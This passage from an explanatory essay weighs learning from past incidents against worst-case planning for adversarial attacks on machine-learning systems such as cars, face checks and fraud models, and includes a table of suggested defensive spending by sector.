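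Others argue that designers of safety-critical systems must plan for the worst case, since an attacker can choose the place, lighting and moment in which a system is weakest. They also expect attacks to become more common as AI agents make them easier to develop. Vassilev and colleagues write that the sophistication and impact of attacks demonstrated under real-world conditions "have been increasing steadily". They decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends heavily on the application.

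The two sides disagree mainly about how well the past predicts the future. A car part's past failure rate is a good guide to its future rate because nobody is trying to make it fail. But the rate of deliberate attacks can jump as soon as someone publishes a method that others can copy without understanding it, so the absence of past attacks is weak evidence that a system will remain safe.

As attacks come to require fewer resources, the risk should rise most where attackers already have access and a motive, as with malware filters, face checks and payment-fraud models. It should rise less for cars, for example, because an easier attack doesn't give a stranger a reason to crash one.

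Worst-case planning also needs a limit. A carmaker that spent heavily on rare computed patterns might neglect more common causes of failure, such as dirty signs or low sun. It would be reasonable to plan only for altered scenes that an attentive human driver could handle.

The table shows the spending that each view supports.

| | If past incidents are the guide | What worst-case planning adds |
|---|---|---|
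| Vehicles | Fixing ordinary recognition errors, keeping data for crash investigations | Tests of altered scenes at normal speeds and at night, independent sensors, emergency braking separate from the planner |
| Roadside cameras | Reducing misread plates and false alarms | Overlapping cameras where one missed read could matter |
| Malware and phishing filters | Several different filters, fast updates, tests with simple tricks | Regular tests with automated adaptive attacks, private versions of public models |
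| Face checks | Document, device and liveness checks, searches for repeated faces | Tests with computed patterns and injected video |
| Credit and fraud scores | Checking the most influential fields, limiting attempts | Adversarial testing of models that approve payments without review |
| Standard analytics | Data checks, drift monitoring, access controls | Very little, unless outsiders' documents begin to influence decisions |

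For most of these sectors, the first column is a sensible place to start, because firms can notice losses and improve their defences before the damage becomes severe. Grosse and colleagues found signs of this in their survey of 139 practitioners, where those who had experienced a circumvention reported more safeguards. Learning from incidents is reasonable for a spam filter but a poor strategy for a robotaxi operator, whose first incident could be a death. The harm in the worst-case column therefore justifies spending on defences for robotaxis even without a record of attacks.

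A firm can't choose between the columns until it knows which of its models take input from outsiders and what happens after an error. But *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, a 2025 World Economic Forum report cited in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), found that only 37 per cent of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them.
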